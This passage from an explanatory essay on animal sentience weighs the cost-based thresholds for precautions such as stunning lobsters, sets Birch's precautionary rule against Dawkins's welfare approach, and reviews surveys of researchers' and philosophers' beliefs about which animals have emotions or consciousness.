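These decisions require neither certainty nor the same verdict on every animal. The vet and the cook should both act, although the dog is three times as likely to feel as the lobster. An easy enough precaution is worthwhile even for an oyster, which very probably feels nothing. But the same evidence justifies stunning the lobster and not providing the roomier tank, so giving an animal the benefit of the doubt does not mean accepting every proposed precaution.

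The threshold can change without any new evidence about feelings. A £5,000 stunning machine that lasts for 10,000 lobsters costs 50p per lobster. A small restaurant that used it for only 1,000 would pay £5 per lobster, and the threshold would rise from 0.05 to 0.5. If the machine failed half the time, it would prevent only half the harm on average, and the threshold would double.

The figure for harm is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how intensely an animal feels, if it feels at all. Sebo gives the example of an ant that has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious and could suffer 10 per cent as much as a human. Nobody has measured either percentage, but if both were right, the ant's worst apparent pain should count about 1 per cent as much as a human's worst pain.

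If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it would justify a costly precaution, so we might have to spend large sums protecting bacteria. To avoid this, some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. Sebo reports that the proposed thresholds range from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion. This disagreement hardly affects lobsters, because few people would put the probability that they are sentient anywhere near that low.

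Birch's rule does not use this calculation. He thinks that once the evidence clears his bar, governments should look for the most cost-effective way to prevent the harm without first weighing its prevention against their other goals, because he worries that doing so would delay them for too long. Ng (2017), in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, proposes basing precaution on expected costs and benefits instead. Officials will find Birch's rule easier to apply because they don't have to agree on a probability. But the calculation explains why a low bar makes sense for cheap precautions, and why the same evidence may not justify expensive ones.

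### Dawkins's advice

The animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins thinks that people who want to help animals should not rest their case on consciousness. She does not deny that animals are conscious, but she regards consciousness as a mystery science has not solved, and writes that "all the wanting in the world will not take us across" the gap (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She would rather ask whether animals are healthy and have what they want, and point out that people also benefit when farm animals are healthy.

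Arguing for hen welfare without relying on consciousness has practical advantages. A farmer who thinks hens feel nothing can still see that they are ill, and a researcher can measure how hard hens will push at a door to reach litter for dust-bathing. If campaigners say that hens matter only because they are conscious, any doubt about their consciousness becomes an excuse to do nothing.

However, we can't use health and wants to decide which creatures to worry about, since a tomato plant can be healthy or diseased and a nematode will crawl towards food. A government that writes an animal welfare law has to decide which animals it covers, and the most obvious basis is the likelihood that they can suffer. We can't always rely on human interests either. A diner gains nothing when the cook stuns the lobster, so the main reason to pay for stunning is that the lobster might otherwise suffer.

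The precautionary approach also avoids much of Dawkins's objection, because it doesn't require anyone to explain consciousness. A person who thinks science will never explain it can still think it more likely in a lobster than in a tomato. Birch and Dawkins would also want some of the same experiments. Elwood and Appel's study, for example, shows what hermit crabs want and how much they want it, whether or not we infer that they feel pain.

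### What researchers believe

Someone who needs a probability might ask the people who study animals. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (*Animal emotions and consciousness*, 2024) surveyed 100 researchers of animal behaviour, including 45 graduate students, 20 postdoctoral researchers and 28 professors of various ranks. Respondents estimated how many members of each group of animals have emotions that shape their behaviour, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

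| Group | Respondents who said most or nearly all have emotions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human primates | 98% | 4.5 |
| Other mammals | 89% | 4.2 |
| Birds | 78% | 3.7 |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 72% | 3.2 |
| Fish | 53% | 2.9 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 2.8 |
| Insects | 25% | 2.5 |
| Other invertebrates | 21% | 2.4 |

Fewer respondents attributed consciousness to most or nearly all members of a group. The share was 92 per cent for non-human primates, 73 for other mammals, 64 for octopuses and their relatives, and 61 for birds.

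Zipple and colleagues deliberately left "emotion" undefined in their survey, so the 98 per cent of experts in the table who attributed emotions to monkeys did not necessarily mean that monkeys feel them. When they asked for definitions at the end, 81 people gave one, and only 56 per cent of the definitions mentioned subjective experience or something similar. They did define consciousness, as an animal's awareness of its own existence, but a lobster would not need that awareness to feel pain.

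The sample may not be typical either. Zipple and colleagues sent the survey to American university departments and advertised it on Twitter, so people interested in animal emotions were probably more likely to answer. The researchers acknowledge this. They found no difference between students and faculty, or between neuroscientists and others, but this can't show what people who didn't answer think.

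Respondents' confidence fell along with the share who attributed emotions. Zipple and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers assume emotions are absent when they are unsure. One person who had denied consciousness to all non-human animals explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." But denying it without knowing is also a guess. Some researchers still seem to prefer denying feelings to wrongly attributing them. However, 89 per cent of respondents agreed that ignoring animal emotions carries a scientific risk, while only 49 per cent said the same about projecting human experience onto animals. Marcela Benítez, who co-authored the survey, told Emory University that this "seems like a big shift".

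Many respondents also said they relied on features they considered unnecessary for emotions. Although 81 per cent said that an animal needn't be closely related to humans to have emotions, 68 per cent said that relatedness had influenced their answers. This need not be a mistake, since Sober's argument implies that relatedness can be good evidence of a feeling even if the feeling doesn't require it. Relying on facial expressions is harder to defend, at least for octopuses. Only 2 per cent of respondents studied octopuses or their relatives, and Zipple and colleagues wonder whether popular books and films such as *My Octopus Teacher* influenced the rest.

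Expert opinion is still useful. If most people who know the research think that fish have emotions, someone who calls the idea absurd has probably missed some evidence. But the opinions of a hundred researchers who have read the same papers are not independent, and 53 per cent agreement that fish have emotions doesn't mean the probability is 53 per cent. If every researcher put the probability at 60 per cent, all of them might answer yes.

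Opinions also depend on which experts one asks. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Andrews cites, 89 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that cats are conscious. The figure was 65 per cent for fish, 35 per cent for flies and 24 per cent for worms. For newborn babies it was 84 per cent, lower than for cats. The trials of pain relief in newborns are a better guide to how surgeons should treat a baby than either that figure or the habits of doctors who once operated on babies without pain relief.
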